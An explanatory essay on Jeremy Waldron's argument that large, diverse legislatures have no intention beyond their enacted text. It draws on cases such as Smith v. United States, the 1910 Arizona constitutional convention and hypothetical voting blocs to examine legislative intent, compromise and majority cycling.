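# Waldron's argument that large, diverse legislatures have no intentions beyond the text they enact

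## Legislative intent and what Waldron denies

Legislative intent is the intention that lawyers and judges attribute to a legislature as a body when they interpret its statutes. Jeremy Waldron, a legal and political philosopher at New York University, argues that a modern legislature, with hundreds of members who disagree, has no such intention beyond what its enacted words mean. He also argues that its statutes still bind people.

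*Smith v. United States* (1993) shows why someone might look for a legislature's intention. A US federal statute imposed a long extra prison term on anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime. John Angus Smith had offered an undercover officer an automatic weapon in exchange for cocaine, but he never fired it or threatened anyone with it. Six justices of the Supreme Court held that he had used a firearm, since bartering with a thing is one way of using it. Justice Antonin Scalia, one of the three dissenters, argued that using a gun ordinarily means using it as a weapon.

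Both readings are decent English, so a judge stuck between them will naturally ask what the members of Congress had in mind. They chose the word, presumably for a reason, and a judge is supposed to carry out their decision rather than make a new one. Even the majority, which relied mostly on dictionaries and ordinary usage, added that Congress was no doubt aware of how dangerous guns and drugs are together.

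Intentionalism is the view that a statute should be read as its lawmaker intended it. Intentionalists want to know what Congress meant, and they treat the dictionary as evidence of that. Textualism is the view that a statute should be read by the public meaning of its enacted text, the exact wording that passed the final vote. *Reading Law*, a treatise by Bryan Garner and Scalia, who became textualism's best-known defender, defines that meaning as what a reasonable reader, fully competent in the language, would have understood the text to mean when it became law. The two camps disagree most often over legislative history, which includes the committee reports, floor speeches, drafts and other records made while a bill was passing. Intentionalists have good reason to read these records, but Scalia and Garner want judges not to use them.

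Textualists and intentionalists are harder to tell apart than the labels suggest, because textualists also use context and purpose. Goldsworthy (2021), in *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism*, argues that Scalia and Garner keep relying on the intentions they call fictional. For instance, they criticize a Canadian decision on the ground that there was no more reason to think "ordinances" were "meant to be" like Acts in who issues them than to think the opposite. "Meant to be" seems to refer to what the lawmakers intended. Goldsworthy is an intentionalist and has a stake in this reading, but the slip is easy to make, and Waldron's position does not allow such appeals to intention.

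### Four things "intent" can mean

"What did Congress intend?" is hard to answer partly because it combines several questions. In *Legislative Intent* (1966), MacCallum imagined a legislature with a single member, which removes every puzzle about groups, and still counted seven. Did the legislator mean to enact a statute? Was this the draft he thought he was endorsing, and did it contain the words he thought it did? Do the words mean what he took them to mean? How did he intend others to understand them? What did he want the statute to achieve, and what did he want it to do for his own career?

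Four kinds of intent matter for the argument with Waldron, and the firearm statute illustrates them all:

- The intent to enact this document. A member votes aye knowing that the vote, with enough others, will turn this bill into law.
- The intent to mean something by its words. A member takes "uses a firearm" to mean "uses it as a weapon".
- The intent to achieve a goal. A member hopes for fewer shootings in the drug trade.
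- The intent to cover a given case. A member has thought about a man who swaps a gun for cocaine, and wants the statute to reach him. MacCallum has no separate entry for this, but it is close to how Scalia and Garner define legislative intent in their glossary, as the legislature's "design or plan" for applying a statute to specific situations.

Even for a single legislator, the meaning he intends his words to have is distinct from the purpose he hopes they will achieve. He can pick words that everyone understands exactly as he expected and still miss his goal because the scheme was a bad one. MacCallum points out that a judge who then stretches the words to reach the goal is overriding the meaning the legislator had counted on. A reader can normally understand the words without first knowing the purpose. The words are usually the best evidence of the purpose, and a reader must understand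 them before using them as evidence.

A statute's words are intelligible because of their conventional meaning, which is what words mean by the shared rules of a language, whoever uses them. A legislator can exploit those rules but for the most part cannot create them, and he can get them wrong. MacCallum holds that knowing the conventions gives a reader good evidence of what the legislator expected. Waldron relies on the conventions without drawing that further inference about the legislator.

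In Smith's case, Congress undoubtedly intended to enact the statute. Its goal is easy to guess but gives the judge little help, since a gun can go off in a drug deal whether it is there as protection or as payment. The judge would most like to find an intention about barter, but most of Congress's 535 members probably never formed one.

### Waldron's three claims

Waldron developed the position over about fourteen years. It first appeared in his 1995 essay *Legislators' Intentions and Unintentional Legislation*, written for a collection edited by the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor. In a Maryland lecture that year, *The Dignity of Legislation*, he suggested that a legal system that gives the last word to an assembly of hundreds may need a different jurisprudence from one built around the edicts of a single rational law-giver. He published two books in 1999. *Law and Disagreement* includes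 the 1995 essay as a chapter and is the fullest statement of the argument. *The Dignity of Legislation*, which shares the lecture's title, draws on Aristotle, Locke and Kant for a more respectful picture of lawmaking by assembly.

In *Legislation by Assembly* (2000), Waldron asked why people assume that a lawmaking chamber should have hundreds of members, when a cabinet of twenty or a court of five seems large enough for other work. The last text in the series, *Representative Lawmaking* (2009), began as a keynote address to a symposium on Congress.

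The thesis that runs through these works is really three claims.

1. The assembly has no intention beyond the meaning of its text.
2. What individual members intended carries no authority, even where someone can discover it.
3. A statute can have authority without an intending author.

As Etcheverry (2022) reconstructs the argument in *Dignidad de la ley e interpretación jurídica en Jeremy Waldron*, Waldron refuses to treat a statute as an "intentional product" because it comes out of an assembly whose members have radically different aims, interests and backgrounds. One member may have voted for the firearm statute to prevent shootings, another to look tough before an election, and a third because the party leadership asked, but they all voted on the same words. One can still say that Congress intended what those words mean, but saying so adds nothing to the words.

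Waldron's claim about individual members is that their intentions have no authority, even when they exist. Suppose the bill's sponsor had written to a friend that trading guns for drugs was exactly what she wanted to punish. Her intention would be real, and a historian could find it, but Waldron would answer that Congress never voted on her letter. On Etcheverry's account, Waldron holds that citizens and judges owe obedience only to what the assembly formally did, and that it is pointless to look behind it for some further thought or motive. He is arguing here against Marmor, who had claimed that legislators' intentions can deserve deference where the legislators have expert knowledge.

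Waldron must then explain where a statute gets its authority, if not from an author's will. Marmor and Joseph Raz, whose theory of authority Marmor was applying, hold that a directive binds only if someone with the standing to direct others meant to tell them something. Waldron thinks this ties authority too closely to authorship. He traces a statute's authority to the urgency of problems that people have to settle together, and to a procedure that combines the views of citizens or their representatives with equal respect for each. Etcheverry considers it an attraction of this view that it explains why legislators must obey the laws they themselves passed, which would be odd if the authority were personally theirs.

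A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might agree that Congress has no mind of its own and still consult the sponsor's speech, much as one consults an expert. Collins and Tan argue in *Legislative Intent and Agency* that a legislature is an agent with its own intentions, which can differ from anything its members think, but they leave open whether those intentions should matter to a court. If they are right, the assembly does have an intention, but Waldron's view of the sponsor's letter is unaffected. The replies from Richard Ekins and other defenders of legislative intent also apply most directly to the claim that the assembly has no intention.

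One could also accept that the assembly has no intention and conclude that statutes lack full legitimacy. *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* describes this worry: if legislatures could not have substantive intentions, lawmaking would be a strange ritual, the statute book would resemble the scattered bones a shaman throws, and laws would have formal legitimacy at most. The essay avoids that result by defending a form of legislative intent. Waldron has to avoid it by showing that authority does not need an author. If he cannot show this, even a successful proof that the assembly has no intention would give nobody a reason to obey the text.

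### What he grants

Waldron accepts that members of Congress have intentions, often strong ones, and vote deliberately, so "unintentional" in his 1995 title does not mean that statutes pass by accident. He also accepts that words have meanings, and his position depends on this because he leaves courts only the text to work with. *The Nature of Legislative Intent*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Ekins's book of the same name, places him among those who would understand statutes by the conventional meanings of their words. It also reports Ekins's answer that nobody can understand a use of language without reference to the intentions of its users.

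Etcheverry notes that Waldron also accepts that statutes need interpreting and that their literal sense often fails to settle how they apply. In an earlier essay, from 1994, Waldron even thought a limited amount of indeterminacy desirable, because a contested term in a statute lets people carry on an argument outside the legislature.

Waldron rules out appeals to what legislators intended beyond the text, but he does not choose between the competing answers in Smith. The majority and the dissent both argued mainly about how English speakers talk of using a gun, and Waldron could accept either argument. Etcheverry complains that Waldron has never developed a settled theory of interpretation, and that his later writings drift from textualism towards reading statutes by their purposes and their place in the legal system as a whole. Waldron does lack a settled theory, but a thesis about where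 a statute's authority lies need not include a method for deciding every hard case.

Waldron's thesis covers only ordinary statutes. He treats constitutions separately and finds appeals to the American framers' intentions even less plausible, partly because people disagree about whether "the framers" are the drafters, the delegates at Philadelphia or the ratifiers.

### Hidden intent and back-room deals

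An older and weaker doubt about legislative intent is that it exists but is hard to find. In 1930 Max Radin, an American law professor, combined this with the stronger doubt that it exists at all, arguing that genuine legislative intent is at best rare and that the records would not reveal it in any case. James Landis answered that it is quite ordinary and that the records show it clearly where it exists. Collins and Tan distinguish "metaphysical" scepticism, which holds that there is no such intent, from "epistemic" scepticism, which holds that nobody can discover it. Scalia and Garner waver between the two. Goldsworthy points out that they call the genuine intent of legislators "nonexistent" on one page and, on another, either a legal fiction or "an unascertainable reality".

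If Congress had a hidden intent, better records could help courts find it. For example, Congress could ask every member about bartered guns in a questionnaire before the final vote. On Waldron's view, even 535 honest answers would show only what individual members thought, because Congress has no intention beyond the text for a court to find.

*The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* groups Waldron with Ronald Dworkin and Heidi Hurd as skeptics on empirical grounds. They doubt that several hundred legislators, many of whom have not read the bill, ever have individual intentions that match well enough to form a collective one, but they do not much question whether a group could have an intention in principle. This reading fits Waldron's emphasis on size and diversity, and it means that his argument does not apply to a couple who intend to take a walk together. It also means that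 evidence about how assemblies work could count against his claim, whereas no such evidence would show that a sponsor's private letter has the force of law.

Flanagan's *Collective Mental Action* (2025) describes scepticism of one kind or another about legislative intention as the dominant view among legal philosophers and political scientists. Lord Sales, a justice of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, argued for legislative intention in *In Defence of Legislative Intention* (2019) and counted the judges Sir John Laws and Kenneth Hayne among its critics.

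Some people reach a similar conclusion because they have a low opinion of legislatures. They see a statute as only the result of trades among interest groups, so they find no intention behind it. Waldron accepts some of the facts behind this view. In *Representative Lawmaking* he has no doubt that members strike deals in smoke-filled rooms, though he adds that the public at least knows the deals are about making law. He even welcomes some of the self-interest, because a member who explains how a bill will hurt farmers in her district gives the assembly information it needs and would not otherwise get.

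Waldron rejects the verdict in the title of one panel at the symposium he was addressing, "an unprincipled, incoherent, undignified mess". He countered it with Machiavelli's remark that good laws may come out of the very tumults that people thoughtlessly condemn.

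## Why a large, diverse assembly needs a fixed text

Many political thinkers have doubted that a noisy assembly can make good laws, and Machiavelli's remark does not explain how it could. Rousseau held in *The Social Contract* (1762) that only the people can make a law binding, but he could not see how a "blind multitude" would draft one, so he gave the drafting to an exceptional lawgiver. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), thought a large assembly as unfit to write laws as to run a government department. He argued that every clause has to fit every other, and that members who amend a bill from the floor will spoil the fit. He wanted a commission no bigger than a cabinet to write the bills, which Parliament could pass, reject or send back but not reword.

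Walter Bagehot, in *The English Constitution* (1867), was surprised that the House of Commons worked at all. It had 658 members with different interests and manners, and the English had a saying that a big meeting never does anything. He thought it worked because the members followed their party leaders.

Waldron gives a different explanation in the Maryland lecture, which the Maryland Law Review published in 1995, and again in chapters 3 and 4 of *Law and Disagreement*. He agrees that hundreds of very different people cannot work the way a small group does, and he thinks this helps explain why a statute consists of an exact set of words.

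### What a crowd knows

Waldron begins his answer to the doubters with Aristotle, who argued in the *Politics* that many ordinary people judging together can do better than a few excellent ones. Aristotle said that a dinner to which every guest contributes can likewise be better than one that a single host pays for. He also thought crowds were good judges of music and poetry, because different listeners notice different parts. Waldron prefers Aristotle's argument to Condorcet's theorem about majority voting, which Condorcet himself did not treat as a case for large assemblies.

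The comparison works only if the guests bring different dishes. If every member knew the same things, five hundred would know no more than five. Waldron expects that political scientists would advise a new democracy to set up a chamber of hundreds, even though they often remark that committees and cabinets hold most of the real power. He calls this preference a "constitutional instinct" and thinks diversity is the reason for it.

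Waldron argues that a legislature needs diverse knowledge, experience and interests as well as diverse opinions. He complains that people often imagine a deliberative body as like a panel at a philosophy conference, where the organizers look for a variety of theories. Where conditions differ between north and south, or town and country, he wants members from both. He also wants labor unionists as well as big business, women to speak about measures that affect women and men differently, and members of ethnic minorities who can point out effects the majority did not anticipate.

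Waldron keeps interests on this list because a law's effect on people's interests is often the main issue. Many people would leave them off, because they think legislators should debate the issues and ignore who gains and who loses. Suppose, to borrow an example he uses for another purpose, that a country is about to introduce conscription and has to decide whether to exempt workers on labor-intensive farms. Legislators may all agree that the burden should fall fairly, but they still have to turn that principle into definitions, exceptions and procedures. To do that, they need to know what happens to a farm when half its workers leave in August, which a member from a farming district can tell them.

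She also speaks for the interests of farming in general rather than the personal wishes of each farmer she represents. Waldron thinks this makes representatives better suited to lawmaking than the whole people voting directly, which was Rousseau's ideal. A proper law applies to categories of people, such as farm workers or students, and never to named individuals, so it helps if the people who debate it also speak for categories.

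Aristotle's dinner is an imperfect model of lawmaking because guests can eat unrelated dishes, whereas the clauses of a statute have to work together, which was Mill's worry. Aristotle gives a reason to think a large assembly has the knowledge it needs, but does not explain how several hundred people combine that knowledge into one law.

### From diversity to exact wording

A few friends planning a holiday can manage without any procedure because they share a great deal that nobody has to state. When one of them says "like last year, but not so hot", the others know what she means. They interrupt each other, drop subjects and come back to them, and everyone can still tell when they have decided.

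Waldron argues that legislators cannot rely on unspoken understandings when they talk to each other, because they come from different communities and may disagree even about what counts as a relevant reason. These differences also make it worth bringing them together.

Waldron asks readers to imagine a chamber without rules. The members would talk past one another, and nobody could be sure that two speakers who seemed to disagree were discussing the same proposal. In the conscription debate, one member might describe her brother's dairy farm while the next attacked the idea of having an army and a third replied to something said an hour earlier. Someone might call out that he agreed, without making clear with whom. Afterwards some members would believe that they had exempted all farm workers, others that they had exempted only farmers' sons, and others that they had not yet discussed exemptions.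 Little of the members' combined knowledge, which Aristotle was counting on, would get into the law.

So a large, diverse assembly needs formal rules of order. One person speaks at a time and keeps to the question, members take amendments in a set sequence, and the chair eventually closes the debate and calls a vote. The chair cannot apply these rules unless there is a definite question before the chamber. To stop a speaker who has strayed from the question, the chair must be able to state it. A member who wants to exempt fishing crews as well has to show where in the sentence to add them. And a vote settles something only if everyone who votes aye is voting for the same thing.

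An agreed text makes all this possible, and members can use it without agreeing on anything else, including why they want the bill. They therefore have reason to care about the exact wording long before any court sees it. Mill's parliament would also have had a fixed text, but its members could not have changed it. The member from the farming district could have shared her knowledge in a speech, but she could not have used it to shape the law's wording.

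Real procedure largely follows this pattern. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Markups* (2010) explains how committees of the US House of Representatives prepare bills in sessions called markups. Planning for a markup begins with choosing a text, which can be a bill a member has introduced, a subcommittee's version or a new draft. The committee then debates and votes on amendments to that text.

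The Quill Project, an Oxford group that studies how assemblies negotiate documents, describes similar habits in procedures that go back to the British Parliament. Anyone who wants a change has to propose specific wording. This keeps the discussion from becoming too general and helps members keep track of what they have agreed. Where a legislature has two chambers, both must agree to the same text. Most members of one chamber did not hear the debate in the other, so they are even less able to rely on what its members took for granted.

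Waldron offers his account as a hypothesis about why statutes have an authoritative wording, and he does not claim that it is the full explanation. Even an absolute monarch issues decrees in exact words, because subjects have to know what to obey, and that is reason enough for a fixed text even if nobody debates it. Waldron adds a reason that applies only to assemblies and gets stronger as they become larger and more diverse. At the end of the lecture, he also concedes that philosophers may turn out to be able to do all their thinking about law without asking who makes it, and objects only to their assuming so from the start.

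Members do have to share an acceptance of the rules for the rules to work. Flanagan points out that constitutions do not supply a complete procedure. The US Constitution requires both houses to pass a bill and present it to the president, but it lets each house make its own rules and has no rule for settling disputes over what comes to a vote. Flanagan does not think custom can complete the procedure, because members who foresee that a procedure will make them lose have a reason to disrupt it. He instead builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's suggestion that legislators share preferences about procedure.

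If Flanagan is right, Waldron's legislators have more in common than the contrast with friends suggests. Waldron can accept this. Even if all members prefer *Robert's Rules of Order*, the American manual for running meetings, a judge will learn nothing about farm workers from that preference. But defenders of legislative intent can also start from this shared acceptance of procedure, and they think more follows from it than Waldron allows.

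### A confused vote in Arizona

The convention that wrote Arizona's constitution in 1910 had elaborate rules and at one point lost control of them, so its records give some idea of what such rules are for. Jarnach studies the episode in *Negotiating the Arizona Constitution*. She is an editor at the Quill Project, so her reading is not independent of the project's general account.

The fifty-two delegates to Arizona's convention in Phoenix adopted fifty-eight rules and used *Robert's Rules* for everything else. Any delegate could propose a provision, but only in writing. The delegates considered each proposal seven times and could reject it at five of those stages. Washington's convention of 1889, from which Arizona borrowed some of its text, used a simpler process in which committees drafted whole articles from the delegates' proposals. Although the number of stages differed, both conventions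 amended and voted on written provisions.

The trouble in Arizona arose over a labor section that would have guaranteed people the right to form unions, to strike, to boycott businesses, and to speak and write about doing so. Two delegates, A.C. Baker and W.T. Webb, moved to delete the section. A third, Thomas Feeney, moved to delete only the last part, so that the right to organize and strike would remain. The chairman wanted to vote on the full deletion first. Another delegate, Mulford Windsor, called this "manifestly unfair", since a majority might want to keep the section once they had amended it. The chairman gave way, and Feeney's motion passed. Then the chairman put the original motion to delete everything, as though Feeney's had never passed. The delegates passed that too, and the whole section was deleted.

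Three accounts of the debate survive, and they conflict. The *Arizona Republican*, a newspaper, reported that Feeney's motion failed. The minutes record that it passed, but it is unclear whether it changed the section itself or only the motion to delete it. The official record includes another delegate's attempt to have the shortened section adopted, which neither of the other accounts mentions. All three accounts agree only that the section was gone at the end.

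Jarnach argues that the confusion casts doubt on whether a majority wanted this result. The delegates were sitting as a committee of the whole, a less formal version of the full convention, and they could have restored the section when the convention met to consider the committee's work. Nobody tried, which may mean that most of them were content, though Jarnach notes that the same people sat in both bodies and were presumably still confused.

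The episode supports Waldron's claim that members need to know exactly which words they are voting on. It also shows that a text is not enough without working rules, because the section had a definite wording and the delegates still got lost once they disagreed about what each motion would do to it. The episode gives weaker support to his starting point, since the convention had only fifty-two people, far fewer than Congress has, and progressives dominated it. People with much in common can evidently get just as confused, and diversity may be only one of several reasons why meetings need rules and texts.

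### From the chamber to the reader

Waldron still has to explain why judges and citizens, who take no part in the debate, should treat the exact wording as authoritative. One of his two arguments concerns the quality of the assembly's judgment. Suppose people have reason to follow a statute because several hundred members with different experience are likely to judge better than one person would. (This is roughly Raz's test of authority.) The members can judge better only if they debate in an orderly way, which requires a fixed text. Anyone who respects the assembly's judgment should therefore respect the textual form in which the assembly was able to reach it. A judge who replaces the words with something more sensible substitutes one person's judgment for what hundreds of people worked out together.

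Pojanowski (2015), in *Reading Statutes in the Common Law Tradition*, argues for similar deference using the history of the common law, the body of rules that English and American judges built up case by case. He argues that courts should defer to reasonably clear statutes because a legislature has a better process for turning a community's norms into law. That process often produces untidy compromises whose reasoning is hard for outsiders to reconstruct, and a judge who tidies one up is trying to do a whole legislature's work alone.

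This is a good argument against judges who update or improve statutes. But Pojanowski uses it to defend both textualism and intentionalism, so a judge who respects the assembly's process still has to choose between them.

Waldron could answer that a committee report has not been through the same process as the text, since a few people wrote it and the rest of the chamber never went through it line by line. That is a fair reason not to treat the report as law, but it does not show that judges should refuse to read it. Congress never debated the dictionaries that the majority relied on in *Smith* either. Waldron would have to reply that a dictionary differs because it records rules of language that all the members shared, while a report records what some of them thought. He may be right, but that is a claim about how words get their meaning, and the need for orderly debate does not support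 it.

His other argument is about fairness to the people the legislators represent. If citizens owe respect to a system that gives each community a fair voice, they should also respect the way representatives of such different communities have to work. Suppose the conscription law exempts "agricultural workers", and its sponsor said in a speech that she meant to include loggers. The members from the cities voted on the words "agricultural workers". A judge who adopts the sponsor's reading may give her district something the others never agreed to. This argument is stronger than the one about good judgment, because it holds even if the assembly is no wiser than anyone else.

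But respect for citizens can also be a reason to read more than the text. Bell, a law professor, argues that a legislature owes the public an explanation of its statutes, because the people are sovereign and have a right to be treated as autonomous. In Bell's view, courts should encourage these explanations by giving them weight. Bell would let judges use only a small part of the legislative history, mainly committee reports and statements by floor managers, the members who steer a bill through debate.

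A judge could follow Bell's advice without believing that the assembly has an intention. Suppose the committee report said plainly that the exemption covered loggers, and the city members had it in front of them when they voted. They would have much less to complain about if the judge relied on that report than if the judge relied on a private letter. Waldron's account of debate gives readers good reason not to override or replace the words. To rule out other guidance where the words are unclear, he also needs his separate claim that what members thought, beyond what they enacted, has no authority.

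Votes on amendments are a harder case for Waldron than speeches, because the whole chamber takes them, under its rules and on definite wording. If the members had voted down a proposal to add "and forestry" to the exemption, a judge could point to a formal decision about loggers. But such votes can also mislead. In Arizona, Baker and Webb moved to delete a section on the right to organize, calling it "unnecessary and uncalled for" because people had that right at all times. Reading the deletion as a vote against unions would ignore their reason. The vote settled that the section would not be in the constitution, but other delegates may have voted for the deletion because they disliked unions, and the result does not show how many did.

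Defenders of legislative intent object more basically that legislators do not meet in order to agree on texts. Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, an essay that draws on Ekins, argues that they act to change the law, by giving people new reasons to do some things and not others. On this view, legislators see the text as a vehicle for what they have enacted. Ekins also draws the opposite lesson from how assemblies organize themselves. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports, he argues that offices, parties and hierarchies help assemblies act for reasons, even though these arrangements give some members more control over the agenda than others.

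The essay is surely right that legislators want to change the law, not just approve its wording. Supporters of the conscription bill, for example, want to change who has to serve. But a member from a forest district and a member from a city can both vote for "agricultural workers" with different people in mind. They then share a text and a wish to change the law, but they have no shared plan about whether loggers count as agricultural workers.

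## How an assembly can pass a law nobody intended

Every member who voted to exempt "agricultural workers" did so deliberately, but their votes didn't settle whether loggers were exempt. Waldron thinks such gaps between the votes and the law are normal. In *Legislators' Intentions and Unintentional Legislation*, he argues that hundreds of people can vote deliberately under a procedure that produces a statute that none of them, and no collective mind above them, intended.

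Elections sometimes produce a result that hardly anyone voted for. Most people want one party to win, but the counting rules can turn their votes into a hung parliament, even if commentators then say that the voters wanted the parties to cooperate. Flanagan lists Waldron among several writers who describe lawmaking in similar terms. Two of them, McCubbins and Rodriguez, write that the rules of enactment let a legislature convert its "myriad individual preferences (or hopes, dreams, etc.)" into a statute.

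Critics know this picture as the "voting machine". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the phrase for the view Ekins attacks, on which a statute is the output of a process rather than an agent's choice. The review puts the words in quotation marks but does not trace them to a page of Waldron's, so it is safer to treat them as his critics' label than as his own. (Ekins's answer is that an assembly working like a machine would end up collectively irrational.)

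The comparison to a machine fits part of Waldron's view, since a machine that counts votes has no opinion about the bill, yet its output can still be law. But machines do not debate, and Waldron thinks debate is the reason to have a large assembly at all. Legislators can also read a bill before they finally approve it, whereas voters learn about a hung parliament only after the election.

### Three blocs and three clauses

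A hypothetical assembly shows how a procedure can produce a bill far from what anyone planned. Ninety-nine legislators, in three blocs of 33, are adding exemptions to a conscription bill. The business bloc wants to exempt agricultural workers (clause A) and students (clause B). The city bloc wants to exempt students and the parents of young children (clause C), and the country bloc wants to exempt agricultural workers and parents. Each bloc opposes the remaining exemption. A bloc values each clause it wants at +1, each clause it opposes at −1, and having no bill at 0.

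| | A: agricultural workers | B: students | C: parents | Whole bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business bloc | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| City bloc | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Country bloc | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Vote | 66–33 | 66–33 | 66–33 | 99–0 |

Each clause passes because two blocs want it. Each bloc then votes for the finished bill because it prefers getting two clauses it wants and one it opposes to having no bill. The bill passes unanimously, although no bloc planned it and each would have preferred a bill with only the two clauses it wanted, which would be worth +2 to that bloc.

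In *Authority, Democracy, and Legislative Intent*, Vraciu (2023) treats the intention behind a statute as that of the democratic majority that enacts it. This bill had a different majority for each clause, then passed unanimously. Someone who looked only at the final vote would not know that a different third of the chamber had opposed each clause.

The two-thirds majorities for clauses A and B also overlapped only in the business bloc, a third of the chamber, so no majority wanted both. That matters if the clauses conflict. Suppose clause A exempts agricultural workers for life, while clause B only postpones a student's service until graduation. It is then unclear whether a student who works on a farm must serve after she graduates, and even the members who voted for both clauses may never have considered her case.

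*Legal reasoning* (2014), a Crooked Timber blog post, raises a worry about judges who assume that the right method will always find an answer in the law, because one law might contain contradictory clauses with contradictory arguments behind them. In *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, Tan (2024) is less troubled by such conflicts, noting that a person can want both to lose weight and to eat fast food, and that the conflict does not make either desire unreal.

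That is true, but a person with conflicting desires can think about them and decide which matters more. In the assembly, the conflicting desires belong to different people, each of whom may be consistent. To decide between the clauses, the members would have to hold another vote.

### Meaning to make a compromise

Legislators can prefer a different bill and still fully intend to pass this one. Suppose a union asks for a 6 percent raise, the employer offers 2 percent, and they settle on 4. Neither side wanted 4 percent most, but both meant to agree to it. The 99 legislators are in the same position, because they knew the bill contained all three clauses and voted for it anyway.

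This example therefore supports the idea of unintentional legislation less than it first seems to. It would give more support if the assembly never voted on the whole bill. Suppose each bloc values the clause it doesn't want at −3 instead of −1. Two blocs still want each clause, so every clause still passes by 66 to 33, but the whole bill is now worth −1 to every member and would lose a final vote by 99 to 0. An assembly that voted only clause by clause would enact the bill even though every member thought it worse than no law.

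A final vote prevents that result, as long as members understand what they are voting on. It also gives intentionalists a real collective choice to point to, since all 99 members chose to make A, B and C law.

Waldron can grant that the members all intend to enact this document, but they share no aim beyond that. The business bloc, for instance, accepts clause C to secure a deal, because a bill with only A and B offers the other two blocs nothing. It needs the clause in the text but has no wish for it to take effect, and would be delighted if a court later struck it down.

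A judge who had struck down one of the three clauses would have to decide whether the rest of the statute should stand. The remaining bill is the one the business bloc always wanted, and is worth +2 to that bloc. It is worth 0 to the city and country blocs, so they have lost their reason for supporting it. The judge cannot settle the matter by asking what the assembly intended for this situation, because the members agreed only on the three clauses together.

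A real version of this problem arose in the United States before the Supreme Court upheld the Affordable Care Act in 2012. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews recounts that people wondered what would happen to the rest of the Act if the Court struck down the requirement to buy health insurance or pay a penalty, and whether Congress had ever imagined the law without it. The lower courts disagreed about how to treat the rest. The words of a statute may not answer such a question either, so a judge who follows Waldron would also need something else, perhaps a general legal rule about what happens to a statute when part of it is struck down.

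Some political scientists think a careful reader can still find the intentions behind a compromise. Tan describes a proposal by Rodriguez and Weingast, who recommend listening to the "pivotal" legislators, who want a moderate version of a bill and would not vote for a strong one. These members want the bill to pass without going too far, so they have good reason to explain clearly what the moderate version does.

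This advice is sensible when a bill can be stronger or weaker and some members stand in the middle. It does not help with the three blocs, because none is more moderate than the others. Each wants two exemptions and dislikes the third. In their speeches, the business bloc would explain why farms and universities need their people, and the city bloc would explain something else.

### Majorities that go in circles

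The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, who is often cited alongside Waldron, made a different argument against legislative intent in a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*. Shepsle thinks the phrase "legislative intent" is self-contradictory, and one of his main reasons is that majorities can be unstable. A majority may prefer one bill to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Which bill wins then depends on who controls the agenda.

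The assembly's original bill does not have this problem. It wins 66 to 33 against a bill containing only A and B, because the city and country blocs prefer the full bill. It also beats every other combination of the clauses and the option of passing no bill. The majority's choice is stable, but one can still ask whether anyone intended the result.

To get Shepsle's problem, suppose the army can afford to lose only enough recruits for two exemptions. The assembly must now choose between AB, BC and AC. Each bloc likes its own pair best, and small differences settle its second choice:

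- The business bloc prefers AB, then BC, then AC.
- The city bloc prefers BC, then AC, then AB.
- The country bloc prefers AC, then AB, then BC.

AB beats BC by 66 to 33, because the business and country blocs both prefer AB. BC beats AC by the same margin, and AC beats AB. If the chair puts two of the bills to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who wants AC can therefore get it passed by holding it back until the second vote.

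It would be strange to say that this assembly intended AC, since it would have passed BC if the chair had ordered the votes differently. According to Tan, Shepsle says the search for the assembly's intent becomes a "rule of seniority", because senior members usually decide what comes to a vote.

Tan reports one of several defences of legislative intent, in which two legal scholars, Farber and Frickey, rely on a theorem about preferences that fit on a single scale, such as conservative to liberal. On such a scale, the cycle disappears and the middle member's preferred outcome wins. For example, if the country bloc changed its second choice from AB to BC, none of the three blocs would rank BC last, and BC would beat each of the other bills by 66 to 33. Farber and Frickey argue that recorded votes in the US fit a single scale well enough to make it reasonable to assume that preferences do too.

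Tan also cites Gerry Mackie, a political scientist who says that predictions of endless cycling fail in experiments with human subjects. Kenneth Arrow, who proved the best-known theorem about the limits of group choice, remarked that such problems affect every procedure. If these problems meant that legislatures cannot intend anything, we would have the same reason to doubt that an electorate can choose a government or a court can decide a case.

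If these answers are right, they refute the argument from cycles but do not affect Waldron's. Even if a stable majority supports BC, a judge still cannot tell from that whether someone taking an evening class is a student.

Waldron has a reason to hope that cycles are rare. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes his view that giving votes equal weight, or "equal potential decisiveness", is a way of respecting persons. A chair who can choose the winning bill by changing the order of the votes has much more power than anyone else in the assembly. If legislatures often worked like that, their statutes would have less claim to the respect Waldron thinks they deserve.

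Shepsle has another argument that is closer to Waldron's. Shepsle and Dworkin both point out that a single "yea" can have many different thoughts behind it, which would be true even if majorities never cycled.

### One word and two readings

Clause A is a harder case for intentionalists than the compromise is. It exempts "agricultural workers", and 66 members voted for it. Suppose 40 of them thought the phrase covered only people who raise crops or animals, while the other 26 thought it covered loggers too. A majority of the house is 50, so neither reading had majority support.

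The business bloc knew what it was giving up when it accepted the exemption for parents, but the 26 members did not knowingly give up anything for loggers. They thought the bill already included loggers, while the 40 thought it left loggers out. Everyone voted for the same words, but the final vote cannot count as a deliberate choice of either reading.

An intentionalist might try to combine these individual readings into one for the whole assembly. Among the members who supported the clause, the narrow reading wins by 40 to 26. But all 99 members voted for the finished bill, so perhaps the 33 members of the city bloc should count as well. The narrow reading would then have a majority of 50 if 10 of them shared it, and the broad reading would have that majority if 24 of them did. Members who voted against exempting agricultural workers could therefore decide who counts as an agricultural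 worker.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes what it calls a rudimentary suggestion, that a court consider only the members who voted for the bill and had thought about the kind of case now before it, and adopt the view that the largest group of them shared. If only the clause's supporters had thought about loggers, this would again give the narrow reading, although 59 of the 99 members did not hold it. If only five members had thought about loggers, the view of three of them could be attributed to the whole assembly. Tan doubts that something like this would be genuine legislative intent, and gives the example of three informed legislators among 200 who never considered the bill.

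Tan's own solution is that members who have not studied a bill usually defer to those who have. He imagines a bill whose drafters mostly intend a provision to mean one thing. When it reaches parliament, 10 members read it as the drafters do and 10 read it another way. The other 40, all from the party that introduced the bill, have not thought about it. If those 40 intend the provision to mean whatever the drafters intended, the drafters' reading has 50 supporters out of 60.

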